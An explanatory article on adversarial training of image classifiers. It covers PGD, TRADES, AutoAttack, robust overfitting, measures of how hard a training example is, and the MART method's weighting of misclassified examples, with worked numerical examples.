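# Hard training examples and robustness in adversarial training

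## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning classifier resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors. An algorithm alters each training example to raise the model's error on it, and the model then learns from the altered version. The model soon classifies some examples correctly under any permitted change, but it misclassifies others, or nearly does, until late in training. Researchers disagree about whether these hard examples give a model its robustness or reduce it.

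Studies disagree about whether emphasizing hard training examples helps or hurts robustness. Wang and colleagues (2020) based their training method, MART, on the observation that putting more of the loss on misclassified examples can improve robustness, according to *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) came close to the opposite conclusion in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, where they attributed the decline in performance on new data late in training to the model fitting hard examples. Some of the disagreement may arise because the literature measures hardness in several ways, and some because measured robustness depends on the attack used and on when in training it is measured.

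### Perturbations and the min-max objective

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to assign a probability to each class. An adversarial perturbation is a change to those values, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Ordinary networks have almost no defence against this. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack.

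The perturbation budget, ε, sets how large a perturbation can be. In the most common version, no pixel value may change by more than ε in either direction (a limit on the ℓ∞ norm). For small colour photographs, ε is usually 8/255, or 8 units on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use for each colour value. Some studies instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and figures under the two kinds of limit are not comparable.

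Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the weights of the network, x is an image and y is its correct label. The pair (x, y) comes from the data distribution 𝒟, and in practice the expectation over 𝒟 is an average over the training set. δ is the perturbation, and 𝒮 is the set of all perturbations within the budget. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so even the plain objective gives more weight to the examples that the network currently gets wrong.

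The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss under attack over all the images. If the value of the whole expression were close to zero, hardly any permitted perturbation would fool the network.

### One image, step by step

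Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but divides them into 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000.

Take one CIFAR-10 picture of a frog. It consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each). The usual attack for the inner step is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the update

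$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each of the 3,072 numbers would raise the loss. The sign function keeps that direction but discards the gradient's size, so every number moves by the full step α. The projection Π then brings any change that exceeds the budget back within it.

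Suppose one colour value in the frog picture is 120. With ε = 8, it can range from 112 to 128. PGD begins at a random point in that range, say 123. If the gradient there is positive and the step size is 2, the first step raises the value to 125, and another such step raises it to 127. A third would raise it to 129, which is outside the budget, so the projection sets it to 128. All the other values move at the same time, some up and some down. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10.

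The training algorithm then runs the perturbed frog through the network and uses the correct label, "frog", to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. It averages this gradient over a batch of images (typically 128) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The unperturbed image is not used directly in the update. On the next pass through the data, PGD perturbs the same frog again, from a new random start and against the changed weights. The image used for training therefore depends partly on the network itself, so an example's difficulty is less fixed than in ordinary training.

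Danskin's theorem guarantees that lowering the loss at one perturbed image also lowers the worst-case loss, provided the loss function is smooth and the perturbed image maximises it exactly. These neural networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

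If PGD finds no harmful perturbation, that is evidence of robustness but not a guarantee, because one may still exist. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) points out that an attack gives only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training it reached 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Small networks did much worse, and some that were trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although the same architecture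 was accurate after ordinary training.

An image that a model misclassifies before any attack also counts as a robust error, because an attacker can leave the image unchanged. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) therefore write robust error as the sum of natural error, the share of images misclassified without an attack, and boundary error, the share that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. For the network above, robust error under twenty steps of PGD is 54.2%, of which natural error accounts for 12.7 points and boundary error for the other 41.5, so most of its robust error comes from images that it classifies correctly when they are not attacked.

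The same paper introduced TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a separate term for each kind of error:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x'))\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises disagreement between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images, whether or not either output is right. In practice, the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another (*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, 2020). Later methods, including MART, reuse this term with a weight that grows as the network's confidence in the correct class falls.

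When Zhang and colleagues raised the factor 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. A gain in robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the clean accuracy, since a method can gain robust accuracy by giving up clean accuracy.

The gap between robust accuracy on the training set and on the test set also matters for hard examples. A large gap means that the network has learned to resist attacks on its training images, but this resistance does not carry over to new ones. Liu and colleagues distinguish this gap from a decline in robust test accuracy during training. The two usually occur together, but the gap can widen while robust test accuracy stays the same.

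### Why the attack used for testing matters

A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. The clearest example is a network trained against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is large, such networks overfit to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and show no robustness against projected gradient descent (PGD).

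PGD can fail as well. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size, which leaves the attack stuck on a plateau, and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's raw output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its decisions, so a network can appear robust only because its scores are large.

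AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that automatically reduce their step size when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack combines different attacks because a single one can overstate robustness. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.7% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack alone but 40.2% against all four.

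Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. The drops were modest for the standard methods, from 47.0% to 44.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues and from 56.4% to 53.1% for TRADES. Another defence fell from 66.9% to 26.9%.

So a two-point improvement under PGD is smaller than the correction that even sound models tend to need, and some PGD results are worthless. This matters for hard examples because Liu and colleagues, who tested with AutoAttack, warn that methods that emphasise fitting them might not be truly robust. Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimal test and do not claim that it finds everything, but it has become the common measure of robustness. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists each model's accuracy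 under AutoAttack, and it covered more than 120 defence models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### Best and last checkpoints

In ordinary deep learning, people train for as long as they can because test performance tends to keep improving or at least hold steady. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that long adversarial training can instead lower robust test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update), about halfway through 200 passes over the data, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while robust accuracy on the training set kept rising. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried, with TRADES as well as with plain PGD training. Neither gentler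 learning-rate schedules nor larger networks removed it, though larger networks were more robust overall. The cause is disputed, and hard examples are one possible cause.

The figures below are their error rates converted to accuracies. The budget is 8/255, except for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where it is 4/255.

| Dataset and method | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Clean accuracy, end |
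|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), PGD | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Except on ImageNet, where the results were very noisy, clean accuracy rises slightly while robust accuracy drops. Measuring clean accuracy alone would not reveal this drop.

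A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. In the table, "best" means the copy with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, and "end" means an average over the last five passes through the data. Choosing a copy by its test score is a minor breach of the rule that the test set should not be used for such decisions, but it matters little here. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop and got 53.1% robust test accuracy on a smaller network, compared with 53.3% for the copy chosen on the test set.

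The choice between the best and last checkpoint matters far more, because it can change which of two methods looks better. TRADES had seemed to improve substantially on plain PGD training, but its published robust accuracy of 56.6% came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues also used an early checkpoint for plain PGD training, with the same type of network and the same twenty-step attack, it reached 57.7%.

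## Ways of measuring how hard a training example is

Researchers use at least seven measures of how hard a training example is, and these do not always identify the same images as hard. Some depend only on the network's current weights, so an image can be hard in one pass through the data and easy a few passes later. Others average over a whole training run, or compare networks trained with and without the image. A result about misclassified images therefore may not hold for rare images, even if papers call both kinds hard.

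### Measures from the current network

The simplest measure is whether the current network misclassifies the unperturbed image:

$$m_t(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\big[f_{\theta_t}(x)\neq y\big]$$

Here f(x) is the class that the network predicts with its weights at time t, and the indicator **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues built MART around this distinction between misclassified and correctly classified images. The measure needs only one prediction per image, but it gives only two grades, and the set of misclassified images shrinks as training goes on. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost every training image correctly, both with and without an attack, so hardly any image was still hard by this measure.

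A finer measure is the number of PGD steps needed to change the network's answer:

$$\kappa_t(x,y)=\min\{k\ge 0 : f_{\theta_t}(x^{k})\neq y\}$$

where xᵏ is the image after k steps of the attack, starting from the unperturbed image. A low count means a hard example. An image that the network already gets wrong scores 0, and one that survives the whole attack gets the maximum. The count separates a correct answer that one step overturns from a correct answer that holds for ten. It is a rough stand-in for the distance to the decision boundary, and it depends on the attack's settings, since smaller steps take longer to cover the same distance. Some training methods use it to set each example's weight.

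### Averages over passes or over networks

A single reading from a single network is noisy. One remedy is to record whether the network is wrong after each of the T passes through the data and take the average:

$$a(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{\theta_t}(x)\neq y\big]$$

The accumulated 0-1 loss is the fraction of passes in which the network got an image wrong, so a score of 0.3 means that it was wrong in 30% of them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* to choose the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images for their experiments.

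Liu and colleagues average the loss on the perturbed image instead, then convert that average into a rank:

$$d(x)=P\big(\bar L(x)<\bar L(\tilde x)\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(\bar L(x)=\bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

L̄(x) is the average loss on the perturbed version of x over all passes, and x̃ is an image drawn at random from the same training set. d(x) is therefore the share of the training set with a higher average loss than x, with ties counting half. The hardest images score close to 0 and the easiest close to 1, the reverse of most other measures. Because d(x) is only a rank, it does not show how much harder one image is than another. For experiments on hard subsets, Liu and colleagues took the 1,000 hardest images in each class, which keeps difficult classes from dominating the subset.

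The error-vector norm, or EL2N, averages over networks rather than passes. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, defined it as

$$\mathrm{EL2N}_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|p(\theta_t,x)-y\big\|_2$$

where p is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes and y is the one-hot label, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The score is 0 for a fully confident correct answer and √2, about 1.41, for a fully confident wrong one. The expectation is over the randomness of training, and Paul and colleagues estimated it from ten separate runs, stopping each a few passes in.

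EL2N is meant to measure an example's influence on training. Removing one example from a weight update changes how fast any other example's loss falls by at most a constant times the length of the removed example's gradient. EL2N approximates that length well after a few passes through the training data. The score gives only an upper limit on influence, because the gradients of several high-scoring examples can cancel out.

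### Measures that leave the example out

The remaining measures compare networks that have seen an image with networks that have not. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, start from the probability that a network classifies an image correctly after training on n other images:

$$C_{n}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[P\big(f(x;\,D\setminus\{(x,y)\})=y\big)\Big]$$

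D is a random training set of size n, and the backslash means that it excludes the example (x, y). The consistency score, or C-score, is the average of this probability over different values of n. An image that resembles many others of its class is easy to predict even from a small training set, so it scores high. Calculating the score directly for CIFAR-10 would require training more than two trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues reduced this to 2,000 networks for each of nine training-set sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, by using every network to score all the images outside its training set.

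Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure how much a network's accuracy on an image depends on having trained on that image:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=P\big(f_{\text{with } i}(x_i)=y_i\big)-P\big(f_{\text{without } i}(x_i)=y_i\big)$$

The first network trains on the whole training set and the second on the same set without example i. Both probabilities are over the randomness of training. A value near 1 means that the network classifies the image correctly only if it has trained on that image. Leaving out one image at a time would again take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100. For each image, about 2,800 of these networks had trained on it and about 1,200 had not. They also tried retraining only the network's last layer as a shortcut, but this failed completely to detect memorised examples.

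Deep networks fit nearly all their training images, so the first term is usually close to 1. Feldman and Zhang point out that the memorisation value is then roughly one minus the consistency score at the same training-set size.

| Measure | Hard examples score | Input | When the value is fixed | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 1 | Clean | Never; it changes with the weights | One prediction |
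| PGD steps to flip | Low | Perturbed | Never; it changes with the weights | One attack |
| Accumulated 0-1 loss | High | Clean or perturbed | At the end of training | One full run |
| d(x) | Near 0 | Perturbed | At the end of training | One full run |
| EL2N | High | Clean | At a chosen early pass | About ten short runs |
| Consistency score | Low | Clean | Once for a dataset and training method | Thousands of runs |
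| Memorisation value | High | Clean | Once for a dataset and training method | Thousands of runs |

Most of these measures work on both clean and adversarial images, and the table shows the usual choice. Liu and colleagues, for example, also compute d(x) for clean images. The consistency score and the memorisation value take a lot of computation, so researchers get them from ordinary training, where each run needs much less. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, sorted images by their memorisation value from ordinary training before training adversarially on them. They called an image atypical if its value was above 0.15, as it is for about 40% of CIFAR-100, and typical if it was below 0.02.

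### Four images under every measure

The table below gives invented values for four invented pictures from a dataset like CIFAR-10: an ordinary frog, a cat that looks much like a dog, an ostrich labelled "bird" in a dataset with hardly any other ostriches, and a ship mislabelled "truck". The first six rows describe a network during 200 passes of adversarial training. The accumulated 0-1 loss is for clean images. The last three rows assume ordinary training.

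| Measure | Frog | Cat like a dog | Ostrich | Ship labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified at pass 30 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misclassified at pass 150 | No | No | No | Yes |
| PGD steps to flip at pass 30 | More than 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD steps to flip at pass 150 | More than 10 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| d(x), with average loss | 0.875 (0.3) | 0.375 (2.4) | 0.625 (2.0) | 0.125 (4.1) |
| Accumulated 0-1 loss | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
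| EL2N | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.34 |
| Consistency score | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Memorisation value | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The frog has a lower average loss than the other three images and counts as tied with itself, so its d(x) is 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.875. If the networks give the ostrich a probability of 0.2 for "bird" and 0.4 each for "deer" and "horse", its error vector has the entries −0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Its EL2N score is the length of that vector, √0.96 ≈ 0.98. The ostrich's memorisation value is 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90, because networks trained on it always classify it correctly and the others do so one time in ten.

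Every measure puts the frog among the easiest images and the ship among the hardest, but the measures disagree about whether the cat or the ostrich is harder. The network classifies the clean cat correctly, but one step of PGD makes it classify the cat as a dog, so the cat has a high loss under attack throughout training and a lower d(x) than the ostrich. Measures on clean images rank the ostrich as harder because the network takes about 90 passes to learn it. A researcher who removed the two hardest images before training would therefore remove the ship and the cat using d(x), but the ship and the ostrich using EL2N or the memorisation value.

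The step count also depends on when in training it is measured. At pass 30 the network misclassifies the ostrich, but by pass 150 it has fitted the image, and PGD needs five steps to change the prediction, compared with two for the cat. The ostrich is now easier than the cat by step count, although its memorisation value is still 0.90.

The memorisation value also has a weakness, because it can be low for an image that a network has memorised. If the dataset held a second, nearly identical photograph of the ostrich, networks trained without the first would usually still classify the first correctly. Its score might then fall from 0.90 to 0.15, below the cat's, even though the network had memorised both photographs. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes this objection and argues that the value instead measures whether a network can generalise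 to an image from the rest of the data. On CIFAR-100, the paper found no correlation between these values and its own measure of memorisation, which is how accurately a network predicts random labels attached to the training images.

### How stable the rankings are

If hardness depended only on the data, changing the random seed or the architecture would not change how examples rank. In ordinary training, this nearly holds for measures that average over many networks. Jiang and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 consistency scores from an Inception network with those from three other convolutional architectures and found Spearman correlations above 0.91, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. But they describe the score as dependent on the architecture and the learning algorithm, and suggest that the correlations may be high because the networks were not very different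 from each other.

Paul and colleagues call the EL2N ranking a property of the dataset, because scores from one architecture worked for choosing training data for another. But scores from a single network did worse than scores averaged over several, so the claim applies to the averaged scores.

Counts of forgetting are less stable. A forgetting event occurs when a network misclassifies an example it had previously classified correctly. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) measured forgetting per image while fine-tuning classifiers on retinal scans and bird photographs, and reports average correlations between random seeds of only 0.37 to 0.59, even with the same training images in every run. An earlier version reported a correlation near zero because it matched images by their position in the training set, even though the set and its order differed between runs.

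Dong and colleagues adversarially trained pairs of networks with PGD and ranked all the training images by each network's loss under attack. They compared the rankings using Kendall correlation, which is the share of image pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.85 for networks with the same architecture but different random seeds, and 0.78 for networks with different architectures. The rankings therefore agreed on about 92% and 89% of pairs, respectively, so changing the architecture added little to the disagreement caused by changing the seed.

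Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that architecture and training length have little influence on d(x). They measure the distance between two rankings as the average change in d(x) per image. Two unrelated rankings would be about 0.33 apart (they give 0.375), whereas changing the architecture or doubling the length of training moved the ranking by at most 0.036.

These figures may not apply to adversarial training, although Liu and colleagues say they used PGD. In the architecture comparison, two runs of the small network differ by 0.0189. In a second comparison, the difference between two runs is exactly the same for ordinary training on clean images, but 0.0857 for training with PGD. If the larger value is right for adversarial training, changing only the seed makes a larger difference than the reported effect of architecture. The correlations from Dong and colleagues are therefore better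 evidence that adversarial hardness carries over between architectures.

The type of perturbation matters more. Liu and colleagues found a distance of 0.171 between the rankings from ordinary training and from PGD training, about half the distance between unrelated rankings. Part of this is noise between runs, since repeating PGD training gave a distance of 0.0857. Still, an image's rank under attack is only weakly related to its rank without one, which weakens any study that picks hard examples by ordinary training and then trains adversarially on them. Other changes to the images shift the ranking further. When Liu and colleagues trained on clean images and ranked test images with altered contrast, the distance from the clean ranking was 0.322, almost as far apart as unrelated rankings.

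The budget also affects the scores. Lee and colleagues trained networks with ε at 0, 2, 4 and 8 (out of 255) and compared the average EL2N of the 10,000 easiest and 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images. The easy images scored low at every budget, but the hard images' average rose markedly as ε grew. A fixed EL2N cutoff would therefore tend to label more images as hard at a larger budget.

### How closely the measures agree

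Several measures that take little compute correlate well with ones that take much more. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a network's confidence in the correct class, averaged over the epochs so far, reached a Spearman correlation of about 0.9 with the consistency score. Jiang and colleagues found that forgetting counts did slightly worse and took longer to become informative, since a network can forget only what it has already learned. Distances between raw pixels were nearly useless, with correlations of at most about 0.15. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.78 between EL2N and the memorisation value from earlier work, which is high, but many individual images could still rank differently under the two measures.

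Difficulty measures taken under attack also correlate with one another. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.95 between rankings by average loss and by average 0-1 error. They also examined a training method that gives each image its own perturbation budget, raising it when the network withstands a larger attack and lowering it when the network fails. The final budgets had a correlation of 0.844 with d(x). Both the budget and the PGD step count reflect an image's distance from the decision boundary, so the step count probably gives a similar ranking to d(x), at least when averaged over training.

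### What the hard examples look like

Researchers who inspect the hardest images describe a similar mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled examples, whichever measure they use. Jiang and colleagues annotated images with the lowest consistency scores as possibly mislabelled, ambiguous, or atypical in form, such as a burning forest or a fallen bottle. Liu and colleagues found that the easiest images of a class look alike, while the hardest are diverse and sometimes ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Feldman and Zhang found atypical and mislabelled images among those with high memorisation values. These descriptions come from looking at samples, so they do not establish how common each kind is.

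Jiang and colleagues found that for some ambiguous images, the chance of a correct answer stayed below random guessing even when the network trained on 90% of the data. With more data, the network learns the usual pattern more firmly, and following that pattern leads it to choose the wrong class for these images. Xu and colleagues show a plate in CIFAR-100 that looks very like an apple. The label is correct, but a network that learns to call such images plates may start to confuse the two classes.

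Mislabelled images rank as hard when there are many of them. Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the quarter of the images that the network learned most slowly included over 95% of those with altered labels. This does not show that most hard images in the original dataset are mislabelled. Xu and colleagues describe CIFAR-100 as having few or no wrong labels, yet 40% of its images are atypical by their threshold.

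The proportions of mislabelled and rare images also differ between datasets. When Jiang and colleagues removed the images with the lowest consistency scores from SVHN, accuracy under ordinary training improved at first, then fell once they had removed about 10,000. They attribute this to the lowest-ranked images being mislabelled and those just above them being rare but correctly labelled. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing low-scoring images was no better than removing random ones.

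In adversarial training, a correct label can still be a poor training target. If a cat image resembles a dog, a one-hot label trains the model to be fully confident in "cat" everywhere within the perturbation budget, including at points that look even more like a dog. Dong and colleagues call such labels noisy. They distinguish this noise from errors in the dataset's own labels, and correcting those errors would not remove it.

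A hardness score alone cannot separate useful hard examples from harmful ones. In the table above, the ostrich and the mislabelled ship have similar memorisation values, 0.90 and 0.95, but a network needs the ostrich to recognise other ostriches and does not benefit from the ship. Feldman's theory of learning from rare examples, which Feldman and Zhang set out to test, implies that this problem is general. If a rare subtype appears only once in the training set, a learning algorithm may have no statistical way to tell it from an error.

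## What misclassified examples contribute to robustness

The usual definition of an adversarial example starts from an image that the network classifies correctly, but standard adversarial training perturbs every training image in the same way, including those the network already gets wrong. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested whether the two kinds of image matter equally for robustness and concluded that misclassified images matter more. They based their training method, MART, on that result.

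### The experiment with two groups of images

Wang and colleagues first trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD with a maximum perturbation of 8/255. The network classified 87% of the unperturbed training images correctly. The other 13%, about 6,500 images, formed the misclassified group. Wang and colleagues compared this group with an equal number of correctly classified images.

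They then retrained the same network several times, each time treating one group differently and training on all the other images as usual. They measured robust accuracy on the test set with twenty steps of PGD. The paper plots the results as curves but gives no numerical values.

The first change was to leave one group of images unperturbed during training. Robust accuracy fell drastically when that group was the misclassified images, but only slightly when it was the correctly classified ones.

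Next, they replaced PGD with the single-step FGSM attack for one group at a time. Robustness barely changed when they did this for the misclassified images, but tended to fall when they did it for the others. So the misclassified images seem to need some perturbation, but not a strong one. They have a high loss before any attack, so one step is probably enough to produce a useful training image.

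Finally, they kept PGD for all images and changed the loss for one group by adding the KL term from TRADES, which penalises disagreement between the clean and perturbed outputs. This improved robustness whichever group it was applied to, but more when applied to the misclassified one. Wang and colleagues concluded that for misclassified images, the choice of loss matters much more than the choice of attack.

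### From the experiment to the MART loss

To turn this into a training method, they began with an error count. Let x̂ be the perturbed version of image x, and f the class that the network predicts. The quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[f(\hat x_i)\neq y_i]+\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq f(\hat x_i)]\cdot\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i]\Big)$$

The first term counts robust errors. The second counts disagreements between the clean and perturbed predictions, but only for images that the network misclassifies without an attack. For a correctly classified image, disagreement and robust error are the same event, so counting both would add nothing. For a cat image, the possible costs are:

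| Clean prediction | Perturbed prediction | Robust error | Counted disagreement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat | Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | Cat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | Deer | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A misclassified image therefore adds at least 1 to the loss, whatever the attack does, and adds 2 if the attack moves it to a third class. Wang and colleagues reason that minimising robust error directly may be too hard for an image that the network misclassifies even without an attack. The second term gives the network the easier goal of keeping its prediction stable.

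Gradient descent cannot minimise a count, so MART replaces each indicator with a smooth function. The loss for one image is

$$-\log p_y(\hat x)-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\hat x)\Big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat x)\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k, and y is the correct class. The first two terms together are the boosted cross-entropy, which stands in for the robust error. The first is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second grows as the network becomes more confident in its favourite wrong class. The KL term stands in for disagreement, and the factor 1 − p_y(x) for misclassification. The constant λ sets the strength of the KL term, and Wang and colleagues used 5 or 6.

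The factor 1 − p_y(x) replaces the sharp split between correctly classified and misclassified images with a gradual weight. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 and every other class less, it classifies the image correctly, but the weight is still 0.55. MART therefore puts extra weight on uncertain images in general, whereas the experiment compared two fixed groups.

Suppose a network classifies images as cat, dog or deer. It gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for cat image A and 0.2 for cat image B. The outputs below are invented, and λ is 5.

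| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output (cat, dog, deer) | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 |
| Perturbed output | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 3.00 |
| Margin term, −log(1 − largest wrong probability) | 0.36 | 2.30 |
| KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Weight, 1 − p(cat) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Weighted KL term, including λ | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| MART loss | 0.98 | 5.98 |

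The attack changes the output for A more than for B, so without the weight A would have the larger KL penalty (1.13 against 0.85). With the weight, B's penalty is six times A's. But ordinary cross-entropy already gives B nearly six times A's loss, and the ratio is about the same under the full MART loss, so MART hardly changes B's share of the total loss in this example. It mainly adds a second goal for B, keeping the output stable under attack.

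B's KL term would be zero if the perturbed output matched the clean one, including its 0.70 for "dog". Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022) object in *A3T* that terms of this kind reinforce wrong predictions as well as right ones.

### Benchmarks and ablations

On a wide CIFAR-10 network, MART reached 58.6% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at its best checkpoint, compared with 56.4% for TRADES and 52.7% for plain adversarial training. At the last checkpoint, the figures were 57.4%, 53.2% and 49.3%. Clean accuracy was 84.2% for both MART and TRADES and 87.3% for plain training. On handwritten digits, where a network has fewer misclassified images to learn from, MART improved on plain training by only about two points, from 94.6% to 96.5%.

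Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, with parts of the loss removed or replaced. Removing the KL term, the weight 1 − p, or both significantly reduced robustness. The weight helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly reduced overfitting after about 80 passes. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with the ordinary version lowered robustness throughout training. They then applied the weighted KL term to a randomly chosen 0%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. Robustness rose steadily with the share.

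They take this last result as support for treating misclassified images differently. But the images were chosen at random, so it shows only that the term helps when it is applied to more data. Removing the weight is a more direct test, though it also makes the KL term larger for every image, which may cause some of the drop in robustness.

The boosted cross-entropy also makes it harder to attribute MART's gains to misclassified images, because it applies to every image in the same way. Altinisik and colleagues trained MART with ordinary cross-entropy on the same type of wide network and got 56.3% at the best checkpoint and 52.2% at the last. TRADES had reached 56.4% and 53.2% in tests by Wang and colleagues. These are separate training runs, but they suggest that MART's lead over TRADES came mostly from the boosted loss rather than its treatment of misclassified images.

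### MART under stronger attacks

Wang and colleagues checked whether MART only appeared robust because its gradients misled PGD. They ran SPSA, an attack that does not use the network's gradients, and it did no better than PGD. They took this as evidence that the robustness was real.

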